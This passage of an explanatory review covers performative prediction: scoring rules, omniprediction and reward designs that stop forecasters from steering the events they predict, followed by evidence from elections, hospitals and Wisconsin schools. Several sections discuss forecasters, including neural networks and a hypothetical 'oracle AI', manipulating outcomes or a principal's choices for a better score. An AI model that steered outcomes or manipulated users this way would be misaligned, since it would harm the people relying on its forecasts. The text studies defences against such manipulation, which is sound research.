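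Kim and Perdomo's original result also requires yes-or-no outcomes and a finite set of possible predictions. They expect that it can be extended to larger sets of outcomes, but that doing so would be technical. Finer predictions require much more data. Moving from two possible predictions to 101, one for each whole percentage from 0 to 100, multiplies the bound on the data needed for the benchmark rules by about 2,550. A newspaper using the method for bank runs would have to publish randomly chosen failure probabilities for thousands of banks and record which ones failed.

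Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to averages over the whole population. With ε = 0.02, the model could be entirely wrong about a group that makes up 2% of pupils. The district can protect such a group by adding losses that count only its members, but it needs far more data to estimate these losses as precisely as the overall loss.

### Later extensions

Work since 2023 has relaxed some of these limits, though usually by giving up near-optimality. Perdomo's calibrated predictors allow continuous outcomes and forecasts but are guaranteed only to be stable. In *From Fairness to Infinity*, Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2024) study a hiring platform that predicts which people will form professional connections. The platform may not know its loss until it has to act, because it is still experimenting to find out which goals work best in the long run. Their algorithm makes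 predictions one after another, and both features and outcomes may react to them in any way.

The guarantee is that no benchmark rule would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that actually arose. Dwork and colleagues describe this as a form of stability. It is useful for a forecasting loss but trivial for the steering loss 1 − y, because that loss, like an externality penalty in retraining, is the same for every rule once the outcomes have occurred. Dwork and colleagues leave open how to achieve near-optimality for many losses at once when predictions arrive in sequence.

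Omniprediction has advanced faster in the ordinary setting, where predictions do not affect outcomes. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) replaces full calibration with a weaker condition that is enough for the model's own decisions. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) handles outcomes with more than two categories. According to *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026), recent algorithms can serve any finite list of bounded losses, with a total shortfall that grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Kim and Perdomo adapted their proof from ordinary omniprediction, so some of these advances may carry over. Using them would require a model that gives the probability of the outcome under every possible prediction, and data that reveal those probabilities.

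### The choice that remains

An omnipredictor can show decision-makers the consequences of each loss before they choose one. If the invented school has equal numbers of pupils like Dana, Eli and Farah, changing w gives the district three options:

| Share of steering, w | Pupils who get a flag | Predictions that turn out wrong | Pupils who graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.67 | Eli's group | 30% | 66.7% |
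| 0.67 to 0.98 | Dana's and Eli's groups | 43% | 73.3% |
| above 0.98 | everybody | 74% | 74.0% |

The board can now ask whether raising the graduation rate by 6.7 percentage points is worth raising the error rate by 13, instead of arguing about w in the abstract. Few people would accept a further 31 points of error to gain the last 0.7 points in the graduation rate.

The errors matter less if staff read a flag as "this pupil should have a tutor" instead of "this pupil will not graduate". The district can then keep the probabilities in p̃ as its forecasts, and they are equally accurate whichever pupils it flags. A newspaper cannot keep its forecast separate in this way, because its readers react to the forecast it publishes.

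The board cannot learn from the model how much a graduation is worth compared with a tutor's time or a misleading flag. Choosing the loss later also makes it easier to change the loss without anyone noticing. If the district raises w from 0.6 to 0.7, Dana's whole group receives flags although nothing about those pupils has changed, and a teacher who sees only the flags could conclude that the pupils are doing worse.

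## Can forecasters be rewarded so that they gain nothing by steering?

A penalised loss and an omnipredictor both require a designer who controls the training. A newspaper that buys forecasts from an expert, or a firm that runs a betting market among its staff, controls only how the forecasters are paid. It may also know much less than the forecasters about how people will react, which makes it hard to set the right penalty. Researchers have therefore looked for rewards under which forecasters gain nothing by steering. Some of this work concerns "oracle AI", a proposed AI system that only answers questions.

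### Why proper scoring rules reward steering

Let G(p) be the score that an honest forecaster expects when an event has probability p. Every proper scoring rule comes from a convex G. If the forecaster reports p and the event has probability q, the expected score is

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where g(p) is the slope of G at p. This is the height at q of the line that touches the curve at p. Such a line never rises above a convex curve, so the best report is p = q, as long as the report cannot change q. For the quadratic score, G(p) = 1 − 2p(1 − p), which is 1 at both ends and 0.5 in the middle. A forecaster who can move q has a reason to push it towards an end.

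Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule can favour an incorrect forecast, even when only one forecast is correct. Suppose a forecast of p leads to a probability of 0.06 + 0.9p, so that only a forecast of 60% is exactly right. Under the quadratic score, that forecast has an expected score of 0.52. A forecast of 100% leads to a probability of 96% and has an expected score of 0.92. The same argument applies to other strictly proper rules. If outcomes follow the forecast closely enough, nearly every forecast is close to correct, and a strictly convex G is always higher at some other forecast than at the one correct forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that such cases are typical. If the reaction curve is smooth and drawn at random from a broad distribution, the probability that a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is exactly right is zero.

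The error does have a limit. If f(p) again stands for the probabilities that follow the forecast p, the best-scoring forecast satisfies

||p − f(p)|| ≤ L_f L_G / γ.

The left side is the distance between the list of forecast probabilities and the list of probabilities that follow. The right side depends on three numbers:

- L_f limits how far the outcome probabilities can move for each unit of change in the forecast.
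- L_G is the steepest slope of G, which limits how much the forecaster can gain by making the outcome more predictable.
- γ is the least upward curvature of G, which determines how quickly the score falls as a report departs from the truth.

For a yes-or-no event and the quadratic score, the bound on the error is L_f/2 in probability. If each one-point change in the forecast changes the event's probability by 0.2 points, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most ten points. The forecast for the drug with a placebo effect of that strength was off by about five points. When L_f is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the forecast's distance from it is at most the same bound divided by 1 − L_f.

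Oesterheld and colleagues tested the bound in simulations with the quadratic score and linear reactions. With two outcomes, the largest errors matched the bound for L_f up to 0.5. With five outcomes and 948 random reaction patterns, the average error was a distance of 0.10, equivalent to about seven percentage points in a yes-or-no forecast. In these cases, the bound was usually much larger than the actual error.

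### Sharper rules for yes-or-no forecasts

With two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired. Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero shows that a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 has an error of

p − f(p) = f′(p) g(p)/g′(p),

where f′ is the strength of the reaction and g′ is the curvature of G. If the slope grows exponentially, as in g(p) = e^(Kp), then g/g′ is 1/K everywhere and the error is at most L_f/K. The designer needs to know only a limit on the strength of the reaction, not the shape of the curve.

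The drawback is that the penalty for misreporting varies greatly with the probability. To keep the error within one percentage point when L_f is 0.5, K must be 50. The same small misreport then lowers the forecaster's expected reward about 4,200 times as much at a probability of two thirds as at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an AI model trained this way might predict poorly near one half, and that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy at one probability and a few cents at another. They prove that every rule with a similarly tight guarantee is this uneven, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

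With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength. The bound suggests why, since it is small only if G curves sharply in every direction compared with its slope. Forecasts of three outcomes fill a triangle, and such sharp curvature would force each contour of G, a line of equal honest scores, into a tiny loop. But a contour far from the lowest point of G has to go around that point, so it cannot be tiny. For weak reactions, the unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion to L_f.

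### Fines for misreporting

A client might instead check the forecaster's work. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit to the usual reward. A forecaster who reports p̂ may be fined an amount c. The fine becomes more likely as p̂ moves away from p, the probability without any influence from the forecast. Chan considers two kinds of reaction to a forecast. With "drift", the outcome moves towards the forecast, as it did with the drug. With "reversion", extreme forecasts push the probability towards one half, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home.

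In both cases, strictly proper rules fail for every p except 0, ½ and 1, however large the fine. Close to the truth, a small lie hardly changes the chance of a fine, but it brings a gain from steering in direct proportion to its size. A large fine therefore shrinks the lie without eliminating it. For the drug that cures 70% of patients, the best report without audits was 76.7%. By Chan's formula, if the chance of a fine is the square of the misreport, a fine of 1 lowers this to 72.5% and a fine of 10 lowers it to 70.4%. (The fines are on the scale of squared error, where the worst possible forecast loses 1.)

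Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed fee instead of rewarding accuracy, and imposing a fine if an audit finds a misreport. The forecaster then gains nothing by steering, so the best report is exactly p for any positive fine.

This moves the difficulty to the auditors, who must tell when a forecast departs from p. Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as the true probability, and that it is unclear how anyone could fine an algorithm. A fixed fee also gives the forecaster no reason to work at learning p. Under reversion, publishing an honest report makes it inaccurate. If a candidate has a 90% chance of winning before any forecast is published, an honest report of 90% lowers the chance to 64%. Chan's scheme rewards forecasters for reporting the probability as it would have been without their forecast, which may not be what readers want to know.

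### Learning without regard to influence

Forecasters can also reach correct public forecasts under an ordinary proper rule if they ignore their own influence. Retraining ignores this influence, and under a strictly proper rule any forecast it leaves unchanged is a fixed point, meaning it is correct once published, however many outcomes there are. Oesterheld and colleagues obtain similar results for gradient descent that ignores the forecast's influence, and for a form of online learning that compares each forecast with the best one for the outcomes that occurred.

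Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, can also remove the incentive to steer. If every trader is small, none can move the price enough to gain by steering, and the price settles close to a fixed point. This might not hold if one trader is very large.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI model trained in one of these ways could be safer, because it would not choose among fixed points in pursuit of a goal. But the fixed point it reaches can still depend on the first forecast, as in the bank example. The method does nothing to prevent a run there, even though it keeps the forecaster from deliberately steering towards one.

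### Rewards that never favour the bad outcome

Someone who wants to avoid the run has to treat the two outcomes differently. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) study forecasters whose actions can affect the event they predict. A market on whether a company will release a product successfully may tempt employees to sabotage the release, and a market on terrorist attacks may encourage an attack. Shi and colleagues call a reward "principal-aligned" if it never gives forecasters a reason to act against the interests of the principal, the person or organisation that pays them.

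With two outcomes, the condition follows from the formula for S. Let p be the reported probability of the bad outcome. The score is G(p) + (1 − p)g(p) if the bad outcome occurs and G(p) − pg(p) if it does not. The first minus the second is g(p), so an employee who raises the probability of failure by δ changes their expected score by δg(p). They never gain from this if g(p) ≤ 0 for every p, meaning that no report scores higher when the bad outcome occurs than when it does not.

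The quadratic score fails this test because its slope, 4p − 2, is positive when p is above one half. Someone who forecasts an 80% chance of failure scores 1.2 points more if the project fails than if it succeeds. Adding a bonus of 2 whenever the project succeeds fixes this by lowering the slope to 4p − 4, which is never positive. The bonus depends only on the outcome, so forecasters who cannot influence the project still maximize their expected score by reporting honestly.

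The table applies four rewards to the newspaper and the bank, using the reaction curve from Oesterheld and colleagues. The two exponential rules have K = 10 and are mirror images of each other.

| Reward | Best-paid forecast of a run | Probability of a run that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score | 100% | 94.6% |
| Exponential, steepest where a run is likely | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Exponential, steepest where survival is likely | 6.3% | 8.8% |
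| Quadratic score plus 2 if there is no run | 2.1% | 8.1% |

The last two rules meet the condition, and both lead to the safe end of the curve. The bonus does not make the forecast honest, because the forecast that earns the highest reward is wrong by six points. The third rule roughly halves that error, but its penalty for the same small misreport is about 3,000 times as large at a probability of 10% as at 90%. The second rule has the same mathematical form as the third but leads to a near-certain run. If a designer chose an exponential rule only for its accuracy, without considering which outcome to call "yes", chance would determine which of these results followed.

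Adding 2 when there is no run has the same effect on incentives as an externality penalty of 2 on a run. When the reaction curve was known, a penalty just above 0.056 was enough to prevent the run. The bonus is larger because its guarantee must hold for every report, without any knowledge of the curve.

Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any principal-aligned mechanism for n forecasters costs the principal on the order of n times as much as one that is not aligned. A common market design shows where the extra cost can come from. It pays each trader the score of their forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. When the principal adds up these payments, all the scores cancel except the first and last, so a hundred traders cost no more than one. But a trader who moves the forecast of failure from 10% to 60% receives 1.3 points if the project fails and loses 0.7 if it succeeds.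 To remove the incentive to make the project fail, the principal could pay this trader an extra 2 points for success, and would have to make a similar offer to anyone else in that position. These bonuses do not cancel, so the total cost can grow with the number of traders.

### Forecasts that guide a choice

Often a forecast affects the outcome only because a principal uses it to choose an action. The principal could ask for a separate forecast for each action and choose the action with the best predicted outcome. But only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked, so the forecaster could steer the choice by misreporting the forecasts for the other actions.

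Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives a hospital example. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying, or 20% with extra care, and the hospital gives extra care if the forecast risk is above 70%. The best-scoring single forecast is exactly 70%. The patients then get no extra care and 90% of them die, which is closer to the forecast than the 20% who would die if the forecast were slightly higher. Asking for separate forecasts with and without extra care does not solve the problem. The forecaster does best by correctly reporting a 90% risk without extra care and falsely reporting a risk above 90% with it. The hospital then withholds the care, so nobody tests the false forecast. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike lets a decision-maker always take the best action.

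One solution is for the principal to choose its action at random, giving every action some chance, and to divide each score by the probability of the action taken. Forecasters then gain nothing by influencing the choice. The same reweighting lets a school district learn from randomly assigned predictions. However, if an action with a 1% chance is taken, the score of its forecast is multiplied by 100. The hospital would also sometimes have to withhold care that it believes would save lives.

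Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, ask what is possible without randomising. They consider a firm that follows an expert's recommendation and pays the expert based on the prediction and the result. Paying for an accurate prediction gives the expert a reason to recommend actions with predictable results. Suppose the best action has four equally likely outcomes, while another is certain to lead to one bad outcome. An honest prediction earns a quadratic score of 0.25 for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

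They prove that the firm must instead offer the expert shares in the project. For example, say the expert can buy any number x of shares for a total price of x²/2, and each share pays out the project's value. If the best project has an expected value of 8, the expert maximizes expected profit by buying eight shares, which yields 64 − 32 = 32. A project with an expected value of 5 would yield at most 12.5. The expert therefore recommends the better project, and the firm can infer its expected value from the number of shares bought.

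The firm cannot reward the expert for revealing anything else, such as the chance of a particular outcome, without distorting the recommendation. It also cannot let experts sell shares short (bet on a fall in value), because they could then profit from a bad decision. The same limits apply to several experts when any of them might hold decisive information. In special cases the firm can have one expert recommend an action, paid in proportion to the project's value, and another make a prediction about that action, paid by a proper scoring rule.

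The principal can use shares only if it can measure how good the result was. That is easy for a firm that wants profit, but harder for a hospital that cares about survival, pain and cost.

### Paying forecasters to beat each other

Hudson's mechanism removes the need to put a value on the result. At least two forecasters predict what would happen after each action. The principal takes an action, observes the outcome, and pays each forecaster their own score for that action minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero. If an action makes the outcome easier to predict, everybody's score rises equally, so nobody gains by pushing the principal towards it.

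The principal also needs a rule for when forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, the principal uses only the most favourable forecast for each action, then picks the action that looks best. Suppose that treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 25%, and that the reward is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A single forecaster who describes both treatments honestly expects a reward of −0.69. If the forecaster instead claims that A works for only 20%, the principal chooses B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected reward rises to −0.56.

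With two forecasters, neither gains from the lie. If one reports 20% for A and the other honestly reports 50%, the principal believes the higher figure and chooses A, and the liar loses 0.22 to the honest forecaster. If both report 20%, either can gain 0.22 by reporting 50% instead. Exaggeration fails for a similar reason. If both claim that B works for 90% of patients, one of them can report the true 25% and win by 1.19, because the principal still believes the higher figure and chooses B.

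Hudson's theorem generalises this. If all forecasters know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the principal takes their most preferred action, and every forecaster is honest about that action. Forecasters gain nothing by lying about the other actions, but small lies about them may go unpunished. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum reward can work for every set of preferences the principal might have. If the principal randomises among acceptable actions, the forecasts for those actions become honest too, and the principal never has to risk a terrible action.

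The principal can handle a long list of actions by splitting it in half, asking for forecasts about each half, and repeating with the better half. This takes about ten comparisons for a thousand actions.

Hudson tested the idea with neural networks in an artificial world of eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let the networks learn from their influence on the principal's choice. Networks trained with an ordinary score became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the principal's utility levelled off early. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and utility kept improving. A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of the same network reduced the manipulation faster and further than just removing the incentive for it.

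The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that everybody has the same information. Suppose both forecasters know that a new drug cures 75% of patients, but only one knows that an old drug cures 70%. The other honestly reports 50% for the old drug. If the better-informed forecaster is also honest, the hospital uses the new drug and both score zero. If that forecaster instead claims 76% for the old drug, the hospital uses the old drug and the forecaster wins by 0.07 under the quadratic score. Honesty by both is then no longer stable, and patients get the worse drug. Hudson's experiments with slightly different networks did not lead to dishonest predictions, but the networks came from one model and had almost the same information. Hudson names unequal information as the main open theoretical problem.

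The reward also does nothing about forecasters who care which action the principal takes. Two drug-company consultants could agree to exaggerate, accept a combined score of zero, and profit from the sales.

Finally, the forecasts must describe the actions in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes. A forecaster could predict that the diner will not enjoy the meal. The diner would then order something cheap, making the prediction come true.

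### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, break the link between forecast and outcome altogether. An oracle gives an answer, and with some small probability, a machine hides it. Only then does the oracle receive a score, once the outcome is known. If people do read the answer, the oracle gets nothing. Its reward is therefore

R = I · S(F, o),

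where o is the answer, F is the quantity it concerns, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. Since a hidden answer cannot affect F, the best answer under a proper rule is the expected value of F given that nobody reads it. The designer needs no model of how people react. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the scheme for an extremely capable AI system that might manipulate its users, and manipulation earns it nothing as long as it cannot interfere with the scoring machine.

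In one experiment, a small neural network was trained to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was hidden, the company earned its usual profit. When it was public, the company earned 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the prediction. The network's hidden predictions became almost perfectly accurate, but its public predictions stayed wrong. For a company with a usual profit of 6, it publicly predicted 6 and the company earned 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have been correct.

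A hidden-answer forecast is therefore useful when people want to know what will happen if they do nothing. This is what they need from a warning about an epidemic, because a good warning should lead them to prevent what it describes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about identifying future risks. An investor who wants to know what a share will be worth after everybody has read the forecast needs an answer to a different question.

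The oracle also learns slowly under this scheme. If one answer in a hundred stays hidden, it learns from one case in a hundred, and its users have to manage without the answer in that case. They must not ask a second oracle, because the first could anticipate this and predict what happens once people have read the second one's answer. To learn whether a treatment works, they must also carry out the treatment when the answer is hidden, or there will be no result to score. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant that hides answers only in the model the system uses for planning, so real users see every answer.

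Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers, such as the names of companies whose shares might rise. Everyone reads the answer, so the oracle can still make a company's shares rise by naming it. The list limits the harm from steering but doesn't remove the incentive to steer.

### Choosing between accurate forecasts

Most of these methods require less knowledge of how people react to predictions than an externality penalty does. Zero-sum scoring and hidden answers require no estimate of those reactions, and the exponential rules require only an upper bound on how strong the reactions are.

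But rewards for honesty alone give a forecaster no reason to prefer the better of two accurate forecasts, such as the newspaper's 10% and 90%. A forecasting scheme must therefore account for the principal's interests in some other way. Shi and colleagues build them into the reward by ruling out any gain from the bad outcome, and Oesterheld and Conitzer do so by paying the forecaster in shares. Hudson leaves them out of the reward and lets the principal apply them when choosing an action.

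A newspaper could adapt Hudson's approach by treating each number it might publish as an action. Two experts would privately forecast the chance of a run after each possible announcement, and the newspaper would score them against each other on the one it chose. If they know how depositors react, they will report that publishing 10% leads to a 10% chance of a run, that publishing 90% leads to a 90% chance, and that publishing 3% leads to about 8%. The editor can then publish 10%, which is correct and safe. With 101 whole percentages to choose from, the halving method needs about seven comparisons. But the experts must already understand the depositors, because the reward only gets them to reveal what they know. They must also keep their forecasts private, because depositors who learned of them would react to them too.

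## What do real forecasts show about the trade-off?

Most of the methods so far depend on knowing how people react to predictions, and the examples usually used an assumed reaction. Four kinds of real forecast give a better idea of what happens in practice, although researchers have measured only part of the trade-off there.

| Forecast | How it acts | Side effect | Field evidence | Experiments and simulations |
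|---|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate's chance of winning | Voters decide whether voting is worth the trouble | Lower turnout | Voter surveys and exit polls | A survey experiment and a paid voting game |
| A patient's chance of survival | Doctors withhold treatment from patients expected to do badly | Avoidable deaths | No patient data | Proofs and generated data |
| A pupil's chance of graduating | Schools give priority to pupils with a high-risk label | More graduates, if the help works | Records of about 215,000 pupils | None |
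| How much a user will like an item | Creators change their work to get a better score | Content becomes more alike | Real reviews, but no real reactions | Simulated creators |

### Win probabilities and turnout

A forecaster can describe the same lead as a share of the vote or as a chance of winning, and the chance is usually the more dramatic number. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) asked 4,151 Americans to imagine a Senate race in which one candidate shared their views. People who read that this candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5%. People who read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning expected a landslide, with 64.6% of the vote.

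The two forecasts are probably not equivalent, although Westwood and colleagues treated them as if they were. Half of the people who saw a vote share but no probability of winning were also shown a margin of error of two points. Taken at face value, a vote share of 55% with that margin means the candidate is almost certain to win. However, showing the margin made no difference to people's answers.

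About 93% of the participants said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. Saying so took no effort, so Westwood and colleagues also ran a game in which voting cost money. Each of 1,171 players started with $15, joined a team and could pay $1 to vote for it. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a vote share and a chance of winning, both chosen at random. When the chance of winning was 20 percentage points from 50%, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points, and at 40 points it fell by 6.9. The vote share had no detectable effect.

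The players do not seem to have worked out whether their vote would be decisive. Winning was worth $4 more than losing, so paying to vote made financial sense only if the vote had more than a 25% chance of deciding the result. That chance is much smaller in a large group, yet in a follow-up with 238 people, changing the stated group size from about 32 to about 512 made no detectable difference. Unlike the villagers in the dyke example, who pay only if they expect to be decisive, these players seem to have relied on a rough sense of whether either side could still win.

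The forecaster Nate Silver objected that people in the survey were underconfident, not overconfident. In *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) saw no evidence for Silver's claim, but the survey partly supports it. People who read that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning put the chance at only 70% on average. They also overestimated how large the victory would be.

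A more serious objection came from Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen. Their four studies of voting intentions, with 854 people in total, found no significant effect (p = 0.13). A co-author of *Projecting Confidence* replied that a survey cannot detect an effect if almost everybody says they will vote. Gelman considers the null result too noisy to settle the matter, and says he does not know whether forecasts can swing an election.

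Even a small effect could matter in a close race. Gelman imagines that people who follow these forecasts become 5% less likely to vote, and that two thirds of them are Democrats. If the forecasts' followers make up a fifth of all voters, the Democratic candidate's margin falls by about a third of a percentage point. Hillary Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points in 2016 and Pennsylvania by 0.7.

The field evidence is less direct. In American surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote, but they may have differed from other people in ways the surveys didn't measure. Westwood and colleagues also cite a natural experiment in French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. Exit polls leave little doubt about the result, so a forecast published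 weeks earlier would probably have a smaller effect. In field experiments, telling people by telephone that a race was close raised turnout, while postcards with the same message had no detectable effect, perhaps because few people read them.

To count this side effect, a forecaster could add a penalty for lost votes to the squared error. Suppose that a candidate has a 90% chance of winning, that the forecast does not change who wins, and that turnout falls as it did in the game, by 0.17 points for each point between the forecast and 50%. The forecaster then chooses the p that minimises

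(p − 0.9)² + 0.17λ(p − 0.5), for p of at least 0.5.

At λ = 1, the best forecast is 81.5%, which reduces the fall in turnout only from 6.8 points to 5.4. The forecaster would have to announce an even race to avoid the fall altogether, and that becomes the best forecast only when λ is about 4.7.

Publishing the vote share instead might protect turnout without any false numbers, but it would leave readers with a different misunderstanding. In the survey, people who saw a vote share of 55% put the chance of winning at 60%, which was further from the forecast probability of 87% than the estimates of people who saw the probability itself. The squared error of the published number does not include such misunderstandings, so a forecaster who wants to inform voters would have to measure the error in readers' beliefs.

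It is also hard to say how much accuracy a forecaster would lose by deliberately adjusting a forecast. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) discusses work by Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, who argue that presidential elections are too rare to provide enough data to judge the forecasts.

Many win probabilities now come from prediction markets. Contract prices run from 1 to 99 cents, so a price of 88 cents looks like an 88% chance (Fortune, 2026). In late 2025, the market operator Kalshi agreed to share its odds with CNN and CNBC (Good Authority, *The perils of election prediction markets*, 2025). The US regulator of these contracts had warned that market signals could affect turnout. An appeals court found too little concrete evidence for the regulator's concerns at that stage, and the regulator dropped its appeal in May 2025 (DeFi Rate, *Prediction Market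 Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions*).

The voting game gives some reason for concern because its players saw similar numbers, but they saw them without the news coverage that surrounds a real price. Forecasts and markets can also influence each other. On election night in 2018, a flaw in FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Their odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50%, and US government bond yields also rose briefly. Nobody trains a market, so there is no loss function to add a turnout penalty to, but broadcasters could still choose how to present the market's odds.

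### Patients who are expected to die

A medical forecast can do harm while its measured accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest. A model fitted to its old records predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients who would benefit most.

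As an invented example, suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% of whom survive for six months with or without treatment. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive for six months with treatment but only 20% without it. The hospital used to treat everyone, but now treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%.

A common measure of such a model is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who were in the group with the better outlook and the share of the dead who were in the other group.

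| | Everyone treated | Model in use | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Actual survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Expected squared error | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Deaths among 200 patients | 100 | 120 | 120 |

Twenty more patients die, yet both measures of accuracy improve. The AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. The squared error falls because deaths among patients with fast-growing tumours have become easier to predict, even though the model overestimates their survival by 20 percentage points. Retraining corrects this overestimate and lowers the squared error further. The retrained model is calibrated and performatively stable, but the hospital still withholds a treatment that works.

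With the same numbers in reverse, a good model can look bad. Suppose the hospital used to treat nobody and now treats the patients whose predicted survival is below 50%. Survival among patients with fast-growing tumours rises from 20% to 40%, so there are 20 fewer deaths. But the AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.60 and the squared error rises from 0.20 to 0.26, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw the model.

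Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider two groups of patients at a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In this setting, a higher AUC means that the model did harm if it changed treatment only for the group with the worse outlook, but that it did good if it changed treatment only for the group with the better outlook. The AUC alone therefore does not show whether patients benefited. In their simulations, harmful models could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

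They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, it has not changed any outcomes. Either the doctors made the same decisions as before, or they changed them only where treatment has no effect. A useful model must therefore lose its calibration. In the example, survival was 20 points below the prediction when the model did harm and 20 points above when it did good, so the direction of the error gives some evidence of the model's effect. But other changes at the hospital could produce the same errors, and retraining the model removes the errors.

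Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is to give the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers don't have it. They note that guidance from US and European medicines regulators provides for monitoring after deployment but focuses on predictive performance. Their evidence consists of proofs and generated data, so it shows that accuracy checks can miss harm but doesn't measure how often they do.

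Doctors use some forecasts to decide whom not to treat. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a risk of this practice with machines that add oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a model rules out this treatment for patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, the hospital will not notice when better machines could save some of them.

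*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. In the radiotherapy example, this would keep the prediction for fast-growing tumours near 40%, the survival rate with treatment. The hospital would still withhold treatment, because 40% is below its cutoff. The rule itself is wrong, because it depends on how long patients will live rather than on how much treatment would help them.

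A better loss would count 1 for each death and some amount c for the side effects of each treatment. Treating a patient with a slow-growing tumour adds c without saving anyone, while treating one with a fast-growing tumour also lowers the chance of death by 0.2. If c is below 0.2, the hospital would therefore treat only the patients it now turns away. To use this loss, it would need data on untreated patients, which its old records lack.

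### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

The evidence on schools comes from Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023. Each year it estimated the chance that each pupil in the middle grades would finish high school on time. Schools saw a score and a label of low, moderate or high risk. If a warning helps a pupil graduate, the prediction should look wrong afterwards.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied a system that labels pupils by their risk of not graduating on time. The system ranked about 215,000 pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of pupils labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and just under 70% of those labeled high risk.

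Perdomo and colleagues used the system's cutoff to test whether the labels affected graduation. The system labeled pupils high-risk if their score, plus a small allowance for error, was below 0.785. Pupils just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates there is probably an effect of the label. The researchers estimated that a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6, so the effect could be zero. For a moderate label instead of a low one, the estimate was 2.2 points, and the interval again included zero.

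This is weak evidence that the system helped, but it doesn't show that the system failed. An improvement of 4.8 points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The main estimate uses only 1,888 pupils close to the cutoff, and a study would need about four times as many to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The estimate also compares one label with another near a single cutoff, so it cannot show how the system affected pupils at much higher risk, or how they would have done without it.

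Randomised trials of other early warning systems have also been inconclusive. Perdomo and colleagues describe one trial with 73 schools and roughly 38,000 pupils. After a year, schools with a system had slightly less chronic absence, but researchers found no effect on the other outcomes, such as suspensions and low grades.

The system's accuracy over time does not settle the question. Its AUC fell from 0.86 in an early evaluation to 0.80, and successful warnings would cause such a fall. But if high-risk labels had raised each labelled pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, the graduation rates above imply that the AUC of the three labels would have fallen by only about 0.02. Most of the decline probably has another cause.

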